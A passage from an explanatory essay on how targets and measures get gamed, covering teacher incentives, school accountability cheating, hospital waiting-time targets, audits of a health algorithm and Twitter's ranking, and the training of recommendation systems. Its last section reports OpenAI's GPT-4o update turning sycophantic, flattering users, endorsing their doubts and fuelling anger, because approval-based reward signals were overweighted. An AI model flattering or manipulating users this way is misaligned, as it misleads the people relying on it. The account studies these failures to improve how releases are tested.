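Most trials also study teachers who already have the job, so they miss any effect on who applies. Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in Rwanda by advertising teaching posts with a pay-for-percentile contract in some areas and a fixed wage in others. After schools had hired the teachers, the researchers randomly assigned the contracts again, so some teachers who had applied for a fixed wage received performance pay and vice versa. In the second year, performance pay raised learning by 0.16 standard deviations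 through extra effort, and by 0.20 when the researchers included the effect of who applied. Andrabi and Brown class the Rwandan contract as one that combines objective and subjective measures, so paying for test scores alone might not have raised learning as much.

Even in the five-year Indian trial, few teachers had long to adapt. The authorities transferred nearly 70 per cent of the teachers in the fifth year, so most of those then working under the scheme were new to it.

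## Records from schools and hospitals under high-stakes targets

Since the 1990s, governments have rewarded or penalised entire school systems and hospital networks based on their measured results, often for years at a time. They hardly ever choose by lottery who faces a target, so researchers have to find other comparisons.

Researchers can compare results before and after a target begins, provided they check whether results were already improving and whether places without the target improved too. Many targets have a threshold. A school just below it has much more reason to react than a school far above it, so if the two schools start to diverge, the target is the likely cause. This comparison misses any effect the policy has on all schools alike. Researchers can also look for an audit measure, such as another test of the same subject.

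Most of the American evidence concerns the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 and the state and city schemes that came before it. The act required every state to test reading and maths in grades 3 to 8, define a proficient score, and set yearly targets, rising to 100 per cent by 2014, for the share of pupils in each school who reached it. A school that kept missing its targets had to let pupils transfer and could eventually lose its staff. In 2015 Congress replaced the law with the Every Student Succeeds Act. States must still test reading and maths every year in grades 3 to 8 and once in high school, but they set their own goals and must also count something besides test scores and graduation. They must intervene mainly in the weakest 5 per cent of schools that receive federal aid for poor pupils, and in high schools where a third or more of pupils fail to graduate.

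### Pupils near the pass mark

When officials judge a school by how many pupils pass, the school has a reason to favour pupils near the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 200, luck on the day varies scores with a standard deviation of 10, and extra lessons add five points to anyone's expected score. For a pupil expected to score 198, the lessons raise the chance of passing from 42 to 62 per cent. For a pupil expected to score 170, they raise it from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, and for one expected to score 225, from 99.4 to 99.9 per cent. All three would learn the same amount, but teaching the pupil on 198 would add about 40 times as much to the school's expected number of passes as teaching either of the others.

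Neal and Schanzenbach (2007; final journal version 2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, build a model on this reasoning and test it in Chicago. In 2002 the Illinois state test, which had mattered little to Chicago's schools, began to determine their standing under No Child Left Behind. They sorted that year's fifth graders into ten equal bands by their third-grade results and compared their scores with those of similar pupils a year earlier. Pupils in the sixth band from the bottom scored 0.13 standard deviations higher than expected in maths and almost 0.1 higher in reading. The bottom two bands did not gain, and the lowest scored 0.04 standard deviations worse in maths. Fewer than one in ten pupils in those two bands would normally have reached the proficient level.

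Chicago's own reforms of 1996 are a better test of the explanation, because they created two thresholds at different heights. The city judged schools by the number of pupils who reached the national average. It also sent pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 to summer school if they fell below a much lower threshold. Fifth graders faced only the high threshold, and again the gains came in the middle of the range. Sixth graders faced both. Even those in the lowest band had almost a one-in-five chance of reaching the lower threshold in maths or reading, and sixth graders gained more than fifth graders in every band. In the third and fourth bands, the gain was equivalent to more than two months of schooling. Some of this probably came from the pupils' own wish to avoid summer school.

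The model implies that raising the pass mark can only help the strongest pupils, since fewer of them are certain to pass, but may put the mark out of reach for more of the weakest. A better test would not solve the problem either. As Neal and Schanzenbach point out in a VoxEU article, schools would still have to turn all their pupils' scores into one verdict, and any rule for this makes some pupils more worth helping than others.

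Scores alone can't establish what teachers did, but some school staff have given blunt accounts. A staff member at a middle school in Rockville, Maryland, told The Washington Post in 2007 that they had been told to "cross off the kids who would never pass", then those who would pass anyway, and to concentrate on the rest.

Other studies have found less of this triage. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, examined the same Chicago reforms and found that pupils a little below the national average did better than classmates far below or above it, but the school they attended mattered much more. In sixth-grade maths, pupils at the weakest schools gained 0.16 standard deviations more than similar pupils at the strongest, which were in no danger of sanctions. This suggests that schools mostly made changes that affected everyone, as a new timetable or textbook would, rather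 than singling out pupils for help such as an after-school class. Matthew Springer, in *The Influence of an NCLB Accountability Plan on the Distribution of Student Test Score Gains* (2008), found that pupils below the pass mark in failing schools gained, and not at the expense of stronger pupils. The studies may disagree partly because each state set its own pass mark, and where the mark was low, weak pupils were close to it.

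### Untested subjects and missing pupils

Under the Chicago scheme, a school went on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national average in reading, and its staff could lose their jobs if results did not improve. In the first year, the city put 71 elementary schools on probation. Of the third graders subject to the summer-school rule, nearly half had to attend, and roughly a fifth repeated the grade. By 2000, maths scores on the city's test were about 0.3 standard deviations higher than earlier trends predicted, and reading scores were about 0.2 higher.

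Scores in science and social studies, which did not count towards the targets, also rose, but only a quarter to a half as much as scores in maths and reading, and the weakest pupils gained least. Teachers apparently moved time out of science and social studies, particularly for pupils who were behind in reading and maths. Because scores in these subjects rose more slowly rather than falling, this is a milder form of the multi-task problem than the drop in quality among Chinese factory workers on a new bonus. In the Indian trial, by contrast, science scores improved about as much as language scores.

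A school can also raise its average by changing who takes the test. Chicago did not count the scores of many pupils in special education, which gave schools a reason to place weak pupils there. By 1998 the reforms had raised the share of pupils in special education by one to three percentage points (14 to 24 per cent), mostly in low-achieving schools. Among sixth graders with poor earlier results, placements rose by half in the weakest schools and not at all in the strongest. Jacob also found schools holding back more pupils in grades where the city did not require it. In grades 4, 5 and 7, the share held back had been little more than 1 per cent, and in 1997 it rose to between two and a half and three times that level. A pupil who repeats fifth grade has an extra year to prepare for the sixth-grade test.

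These placements may have helped some of the children. A teacher with a new reason to look closely at a struggling pupil may discover a real disability, and enrolment figures alone can't distinguish such cases from cynical ones. Other tactics are harder to defend. The economist David Figlio found that schools were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during testing periods. He and Joshua Winicki also found that schools served higher-calorie lunches on test days.

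### Altered answer sheets

Some teachers raised scores without teaching anything. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for these teachers by examining Chicago pupils' answers to every question on the city's test from 1993 onwards.

Their method combines two signs. One is a large gain that vanishes the following year, since pupils cannot carry forward knowledge they never had. The researchers ranked each class by its gain on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated

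(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class that ranks at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71, while a class that ranks at 0.50 both times scores 0.50. The other sign is an unusual pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry may correct the answers to the same run of questions on many students' sheets, leaving a block of identical answers that would hardly ever occur by chance. The researchers also looked for answers that were too similar across the whole test, similarity concentrated in a few questions, and classes that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

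Either sign can appear without cheating, but in honest classes the two are almost unrelated, so an excess of classes with both is evidence of cheating. On this basis, teachers or administrators cheated in an estimated 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses many cases. When Jacob and Levitt experimentally altered six answers for half the pupils in a class, it detected the change less than 60 per cent of the time. It wrongly flagged simulated good teachers, who produced equal gains honestly, only 2 per cent of the time.

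In spring 2002 the school system allowed a retest to check for cheating. Pupils in more than 100 classrooms took it a few weeks after the ordinary test, under supervision that made cheating impossible. The table shows how much reading scores had risen since the previous year. The average gain across the city was 14.3 points.

| Classrooms | Gain on the ordinary test | Gain on the supervised retest |
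|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains and no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

On the retest, the classes under most suspicion lost more than half of their gain, while the classes that seemed to have excellent teachers kept all of theirs. The retest was an especially clean audit measure because it tested the same pupils on the same skills only weeks later.

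Cheating also responded to incentives. It occurred before 1996, when little depended on the scores, but afterwards it rose sharply in low-achieving classes and not in average or strong ones. Classes whose teachers tested their own pupils were about 50 per cent more likely to show signs of cheating, so outside supervision would prevent a good deal of it at fairly low cost. Jacob estimates that cheating contributed extremely little to Chicago's overall improvement.

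### Gains that another test does not confirm

Honest teaching aimed at one test can inflate scores far more than cheating does. Daniel Koretz and colleagues, in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing* (1991), studied a large school district that had switched from one commercial maths test to another. The average for third graders fell by about half a school year with the new test, then recovered over the next few years as teachers got to know it. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils. These pupils had been prepared for the new test instead, and they scored about half a year below earlier pupils who had taken the old test when it counted.

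Since the 1990s, the usual audit measure for a whole state has been the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that carries no consequences for schools. Outsiders choose the schools, each pupil answers only some of the questions, and many questions require a written answer, so pupils are hard to coach for it. Koretz and Sheila Barron used it to check Kentucky's state test, which had rewards attached to its scores, in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998). Fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state test but did not rise on the national test.

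Texas attracted more attention, because its rising scores were known as the "Texas miracle" and its governor, George W. Bush, was running for president. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared the state's gains on its own test with its gains on the national one. In fourth-grade reading between 1994 and 1998, scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on pupils' race. On the national test, white pupils gained 0.13 and other pupils 0.15, so more than half of the gain on the state test did not appear on the national one. The state test also showed black and Hispanic pupils catching up with white pupils in reading, but the national test did not.

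The state made coaching easy by publishing the questions after each round and writing very similar ones for the next. Teachers also tested their own pupils. But the gain that did not appear on the national test may not all be score inflation. The state test followed the Texas curriculum, and pupils may have learned parts of it that the national test did not cover.

Another team at RAND had praised Texas for its results on the national test only a few months earlier. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the resulting dispute, which broke out two weeks before the election. David Grissmer and colleagues had compared states after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds, and Texas did well. Klein and colleagues instead looked at how much Texas had improved, and found that it had outpaced the country in one of three comparisons, fourth-grade maths. The gain in that subject on the national test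 was large, at 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations, but the gain on the state test was larger. So Texas pupils had made some real progress in maths, but less than the state's own test suggested.

Haney's *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education* gives a more alarming comparison. Between 1994 and 1997, the share of pupils who passed all three of the state's exit exams rose by 20 per cent, while the share who passed all three parts of a college-readiness test fell from 65.2 to 43.3 per cent. The readiness figures are weaker evidence than the national test results because they cover only the pupils who took the readiness test. If more weak pupils began to take it, the pass rate could fall even if no one learned less.

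In Chicago, Jacob used a state test that had no role in the city's reforms. Chicago's scores on it were already rising before 1996, and in most grades they rose no faster afterwards. The reforms may even have slightly lowered Chicago's scores relative to those of other cities in Illinois. The answers to individual questions on the city's own test help explain why its results differed from the state test's. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on questions about basic skills such as arithmetic, which the city's test emphasised, but by only 1.7 points on estimation, data and word problems. In reading, pupils improved on every type of question, but most on those at the end. They gained 6.7 points on the last fifth of the questions and 3.6 on the first fifth, which suggests that they tried harder for longer.

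The state test was also an imperfect audit measure. Until about 1995 it had been the main high-stakes test, because newspapers printed the results and the state used them to put schools on a watch list. Once the city's own test took on that role, schools and pupils may have put less effort into the state test, in which case its scores would understate what pupils had learned. Those scores kept rising in absolute terms, so there is no sign that pupils lost ground.

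Jacob estimates that the reforms cost at most about $447 per pupil a year, including summer school and repeated grades, compared with roughly $3,500 for cuts in class size that raised scores by 0.2 standard deviations in a Tennessee experiment. This comparison overstates the reforms' cost-effectiveness if most of Chicago's gain was specific to one test.

### Gains that lasted

Pupils can learn more even when scores are inflated, as fourth-grade maths in Texas had already suggested. Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, looked for real learning nationwide, using the national test. They compared states where the law introduced test-based penalties with states that had such penalties before 2002, for which the law changed little. By 2007 the law had raised fourth graders' maths scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, with gains among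 both weak and strong pupils. Eighth graders also improved in maths, mainly those from groups that had done poorly before. Fourth-grade reading did not improve.

Schools had no reason to coach pupils for the national test, so these maths gains are probably genuine. Reading may respond less because children learn much of it at home, as Jacob suggested of similar results in Chicago. The national findings also seem to conflict with Neal and Schanzenbach's, since weak pupils gained too, but a policy can help weak pupils nationally and still fail those in a city where the pass mark is far beyond them.

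Even an unrewarded test is a proxy for what parents and taxpayers want from schools. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), Deming, Cohodes and colleagues used later outcomes as an audit measure. They followed nearly 900,000 Texas pupils who started high school between 1995 and 1999, and recorded whether they went to college and what they earned at 25.

A Texas high school's rating depended on the share of tenth graders who passed the exit exams. The state calculated this share separately for white, black, Hispanic and poor pupils, and the worst result, nearly always in maths, determined the rating. A school needed a pass rate of at least 25 per cent to avoid the bottom rating, "Low-Performing", in 1995, and this minimum rose by five points a year to 50 per cent in 2000. The higher "Recognized" rating required 70 per cent at first and 80 per cent later.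 As the thresholds rose, a school could be safe one year and at risk the next, so the researchers compared successive year groups within the same school. The table gives the effects on pupils who had failed an exam in eighth grade, compared with similar pupils in year groups that faced no pressure either to avoid the bottom rating or to reach the higher one.

| Outcome | School at risk of the bottom rating | School within reach of the higher rating |
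|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade maths on time | +4.7 points | No clear effect |
| Newly in special education | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |
| Maths courses passed, out of four | +0.07 | −0.11 |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Earnings at 25 | +$298 a year | −$748 a year |

The state, the test and the type of pupil were the same in both columns, yet pressure helped pupils in one and harmed them in the other. Deming and colleagues argue that schools took whichever route to a better rating was easiest. For example, a school where 78 of 100 pupils pass might need a pass rate of 80 per cent. If it moves three of the failing pupils into special education, where their scores do not count, its pass rate becomes 78 out of 97, which is just over 80 per cent. A school where 80 of 200 pupils pass, and which needs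 50 per cent, would have to move 40 pupils. Somebody would notice that many removals, so the school has little choice but to teach more maths.

Real schools fitted this description. Those in danger of the bottom rating had about 212 pupils in a year group, and only 56 per cent had passed eighth-grade maths. Those within reach of the higher rating had 114, of whom 84 per cent had passed. In the second group of schools, weak pupils became more than twice as likely to enter special education. Such pupils could graduate without passing the exit exam, and they took fewer maths courses. The harm disappeared when the researchers adjusted for special education, and nearly all of the benefit to degrees and earnings disappeared when they adjusted for maths courses. These adjustments are suggestive at best, because pupils were not assigned to special education or maths courses at random.

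In the terms of the multi-task model, schools had a similar incentive at both thresholds, but the effort each response required was different. Where only a few pupils kept a school from meeting the threshold, reclassifying them was easier than teaching them. Closing that loophole might have made the harmful threshold useful, though the schools might have found another loophole.

The long-run gains occurred in the same state and period in which Klein and colleagues found inflated scores. These findings are compatible because a gain in scores can be partly inflated and partly real. *School Accountability, Long-Run Criminal Activity, and Self-Sufficiency* (2023), by Ozkan Eren, Figlio and colleagues, also found lasting benefits in South Carolina. When a weak school received a lower rating, its pupils were less likely to become involved in crime as adults or to depend on welfare.

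### Hospitals

Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, examined a harsher system, which they called "targets and terror". From 2001 the English government gave each hospital trust zero to three stars, largely for meeting a few waiting-time targets, and chief executives of trusts with no stars could lose their jobs. One target limited a patient's stay in an emergency department to four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to about 5 per cent by the spring of 2004.

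Bevan and Hood collected reports of how hospitals had met waiting-time targets. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the week when officials measured waiting times. Some kept patients outside in ambulances, because the four-hour limit on emergency department waits applied only once they came through the door. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for first appointments by postponing follow-up appointments, and a doctor there told a parliamentary committee that at least 25 patients had lost vision as a result. Ambulance services had a target to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some recorded a suspiciously large number of arrivals just before the eight-minute limit.

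Such cases show that gaming happened, but not how common it was. Bevan and Hood complained that nobody could tell how much of the improvement was genuine, because the government did not audit the figures systematically.

Carol Propper, Matt Sutton and colleagues (2010) attempted a broader check in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*. They compared England, which had targets for waits for planned operations, with Scotland, which had a similar health service but no such targets. The targets shortened waits, and the researchers found no sign that hospitals had diverted effort from less closely monitored work or discharged patients in worse health. The eye hospital's patients may therefore not have been typical.

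The four-hour target in English emergency departments seems to have saved lives. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye (2018) studied records from these departments and found that an unusual number of patients left in the last few minutes before the limit, as one would expect if staff were trying to meet it. They used the patients far from the limit to estimate what would have happened to those near it without a target. They found that the target shortened waits for the affected patients by 19 minutes and led to more tests and more hospital admissions, some of which doctors may have made only to meet the target. It also reduced deaths among these patients by 14 per cent, apparently because of the shorter waits and not the extra admissions.

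Hospitals can game a time limit that still does good if delay is itself dangerous. Most ways of getting a patient out within four hours involve treating that patient sooner, so meeting the target largely served its purpose. In Bristol, by contrast, the target covered only first appointments, which competed with follow-ups for the same doctors. The mortality estimate depends on the assumption that patients far from the limit are a good guide to the rest, and it covers only patients who reached the emergency department, not those whom a hospital left waiting in an ambulance.

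Surgeons, like schools, can improve their figures by choosing whom to count. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The adjustment could not include everything a surgeon learns from seeing a patient, so surgeons could still gain by turning away patients who were sicker than their records showed. In *Is More Information Better?*, David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues (2003) avoided this selection problem by studying all elderly heart attack patients in the two states, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons could not choose who was in that group.

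After publication of the report cards began, bypass operations went increasingly to healthier patients. Patients became better matched to hospitals, but on balance costs rose and health outcomes worsened, particularly for the sickest. Deaths after surgery would not have shown this, because that figure leaves out patients whom surgeons refused to operate on. Deming and colleagues guarded against the same kind of omission in Texas by counting every pupil at the first high school he or she attended, even if the pupil later moved or never took the exam. Dranove and colleagues limited their conclusion to the short run, and report cards may work better once hospitals have had time to improve their surgery.

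### What no comparison group can supply

Nearly all of these studies compare people under more pressure with people under less. Deming and colleagues can show what happened when a Texas school came close to a threshold, but not whether the system benefited Texas pupils as a whole, because it covered every school in the state. National laws pose the same difficulty: after 2002 every American state had test-based penalties, so researchers had to rely on states that had adopted them earlier for comparison.

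Some important effects would also reach schools under less pressure. Neal and Schanzenbach expected good teachers to avoid schools with many disadvantaged pupils, where the same pass mark was harder to reach and the threat of sanctions was constant. If those teachers moved to safer schools, a comparison of the two groups of schools would combine the harm to one with the benefit to the other. In their VoxEU article, they called the evidence for such moves only suggestive.

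Records also cover only what somebody chose to measure. Researchers in the Pakistani trial designed a survey to ask about pupils' love of learning, which is how they learned that test-based raises might reduce it. Texas can match former pupils' exam results to their quarterly wages, but it has no comparable data on whether they enjoy reading.

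## Audits of algorithms in use

Algorithms that rank patients for a hospital or posts for a social media company give each patient or post a score. Researchers who obtain the scores can compare them with an audit measure that the algorithm was not built to predict, such as how ill the patients turned out to be. If two groups of patients have the same scores but one group is much sicker, the score is a poor guide to illness, even if it accurately predicts what its designers chose.

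The main difficulty in auditing an algorithm is usually getting access to it. Companies keep their algorithms secret, so most auditors see only the results and have to guess at the causes. The best-known audit of a health algorithm went further because the researchers worked with a hospital and had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, as well as the patients' medical records.

### A health score that predicted cost

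Many American health systems run programmes for patients with complex illnesses, offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose the patients. Such algorithms score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3 per cent of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45 per cent.

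Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for the top 3 per cent of scores, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

The designers had left race out of the data and trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If, for example, each condition led to $2,000 of spending on a white patient and $1,600 on a Black patient, a correct forecast of $8,000 would describe a white patient with four conditions or a Black patient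 with five. A more accurate forecast of cost would not narrow this difference in health.

All the patients had insurance, so the difference in spending must have other causes. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, that many Black patients distrust the health system, and that some doctors treat them differently. The hospital's data are not enough to measure how much each cause matters.

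The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest.

| Outcome the model predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
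| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ only moderately in how well they find costly or sick patients, so a designer could have defended any of them. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the last. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the audit on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to try predicting an index that combined health with cost. Under the original algorithm, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new target cut that excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

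The audit's most quoted figure is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. It comes from a simulation that replaces healthier white patients with sicker Black patients, based on how ill they turned out to be. A forecast cannot use that information, so the 26.7 per cent in the table is a better guide to what a new target can achieve. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so the true gap in health may be wider than the audit found.

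Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, so they could have corrected the scores, but they did so very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9 per cent.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, adapt Kerr's phrase to cases like this one. They argue that training an algorithm on a mismeasured proxy can reproduce racial bias on a large scale, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. In the hospital's case it was hard to detect because the algorithm passed the obvious check, a comparison of predicted costs with actual costs. In lecture slides, Mullainathan (2021) calls the choice of target only the immediate cause and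 asks why the designers chose cost over health. Part of the answer is probably Kerr's first cause, the attraction of a simple number, since insurance claims already record costs precisely.

Giving the algorithm more information can make it worse at predicting the outcome that matters. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the example of crime. Police patrol some districts more heavily, so a person's address may help predict arrest while revealing little about whether that person commits crimes. Adding the address can then improve the forecast of arrests but worsen the forecast of crime.

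### A bad target without any gaming

Cost would have understated Black patients' needs even if no one had ever used it to make a decision. Nobody in the hospital was gaming the score, and patients did not try to look expensive. In the cases of the Chicago teachers who altered answer sheets and the Texarkana contractors, by contrast, the measure went wrong because people responded to it.

The two problems need different remedies. If the designers chose a bad target, they can replace it, and the improvement should last as long as nobody has a reason to manipulate the new one. If people adapt to the target, they will have the same reason to adapt to its replacement. The index of health and cost worked well in a test where no money depended on it. But if a hospital's income rose with its patients' scores, its staff would have a reason to record more diagnoses, and someone would have to keep auditing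 the index.

A social media platform may choose a poor target by showing people whatever they are likely to click on, and people who write posts can then learn to write what the platform promotes.

### What Twitter's ranking promoted

Platforms want to keep users entertained, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) points out that this goal is too broad to help them decide which post to show next. Instead, they mostly predict *engagement*, meaning clicks, likes, replies and time spent. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would spend at least two minutes on a post.

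Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited this ranking without the company's help. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from the accounts each person followed, mixed the two sets in random order, and asked the users about every post. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of users' choices about whom to follow.

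The ranked posts expressed more anger than the latest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading them, by 0.17 standard deviations. They also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but slightly happier too, a combination the researchers had not expected.

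Users in the audit said whether they wanted to see posts like each one they were shown. Overall, they preferred the ranked posts to the latest ones by only 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked the ranked political posts less than the latest political ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking increased the time people spent on the site. Ranking can therefore keep people on the site longer while showing them posts they want barely more than the latest ones, and political posts they want less.

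Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten posts each user had rated highest, out of roughly twenty collected. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than Twitter's ranking, but almost entirely because it removed posts by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking, so asking people what they want may make their feeds more comfortable but no fairer. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated posts in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell a great deal and users did not see more from their own side. These results come from a small pool of posts, half of which Twitter's ranking had picked, and a platform could choose from far more.

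The audit also covers only one point in time. If writers had already learned to produce angry posts because the ranking promotes them, the latest posts would be angrier too, and the comparison would understate the ranking's effect. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

In a newer audit of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 Americans in 2024 how much they valued such things as tradition, caring and independence. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts in the participants' feeds. Participants' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on average) but negatively with those the ranking promoted (−0.15). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than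 for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Replies may explain part of this. People often reply to posts to argue with them, and X's published formula gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with objectionable posts may therefore see more of them. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally, and they recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people.

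### Why longer visits can mean less satisfied users

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a platform could make the same mistake even if it had no wish to sell advertising and cared only about its users' happiness. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl after a guest empties it. The host would be right to refill a bowl of salad, but a guest who empties a bowl of crisps may have loved them or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

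In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as what the user really wants. After each item, the reflective side wants to continue with probability q. With probability p, the impulsive side is hooked, and the user goes on to the next item whatever the reflective side wants. An item is worth v on average while the reflective side is still interested, and nothing afterwards. The time spent on each item would have been worth W elsewhere.

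A visit therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and an unwanted part, which lasts p/(1 − p). The average length of the visit is the sum of the two, and its average value to the user is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If this is negative, the user stays away altogether. The table takes v as 2 and W as 1.

| Content | Average visit (items) | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
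| Starting point (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Interest lasts longer (q = 0.83) | 6 | 6 |
| Harder to put down (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to put down (q = 0.8, p = 0.8) | 9 | 1 |
| Slightly beyond p = 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows show the same visit length, so a platform that measures only visit length cannot tell which change it has made. If it keeps making the content harder to put down, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits, even though every earlier measurement looked like progress.

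Content that is hard to put down can also be better. If v = 2 + 0.8p, increasing p from 0 to 0.5 raises the user's value from 5 to 6, but increasing it to 0.8 lowers that value to 4.2. This is overoptimisation again, and the platform needs another measurement to know when to stop increasing p.

Surveys are the obvious way to measure people's reflective preferences, although the model assumes that these preferences are the right ones. People may tell a researcher that they want serious news because it sounds respectable. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say for reasons like this.

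Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes using surveys in this way. The company asked randomly chosen viewers how well the video they had just watched matched their interests. According to their answers, 48.3 per cent of the videos that the company's existing rules picked out as matching did match. The figure was 63.2 per cent for a model trained on the survey answers. In a trial with more than 10 million users, adding the model's predictions to the ranking raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4 per cent and total engagement by 5.2 per cent.

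Here the two goals improved together, as they do for complementary tasks. But the survey now helps determine the ranking, so it is no longer an independent check. To confirm that the gain is real, Meta would need another measure, such as asking people a week later whether they were glad they had spent the time.

### Flattery and goblins at OpenAI

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

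OpenAI later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and for this update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. This signal and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

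OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial used thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it mostly measured the same kind of approval that the new signal had rewarded. Expert testers' opinions were the closest thing to an audit measure, and some testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this "the wrong call".

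Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the figures look good. Its account doesn't measure how much more the new version flattered people. Because several things changed at once, it also can't establish how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Controlled training experiments can separate such causes.

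In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI examines why its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the release of GPT-5.1. The company later found that two thirds of the mentions came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5 per cent of responses. Staff compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to favour the answers with creatures.

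During training, the model's habit of talking about goblins also grew in answers without the Nerdy setting, at nearly the same relative rate, although the reward never applied to them. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because developers reused the model's own answers as training material. The company removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the habit too. The harm was trivial, but users and employees noticed the problem before any routine test detected it, and they might have taken much longer to notice a less odd habit.

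In both cases, training changed the model to suit the reward, so these failures are more like the teachers' than the hospital algorithm's.

### How common such failures are

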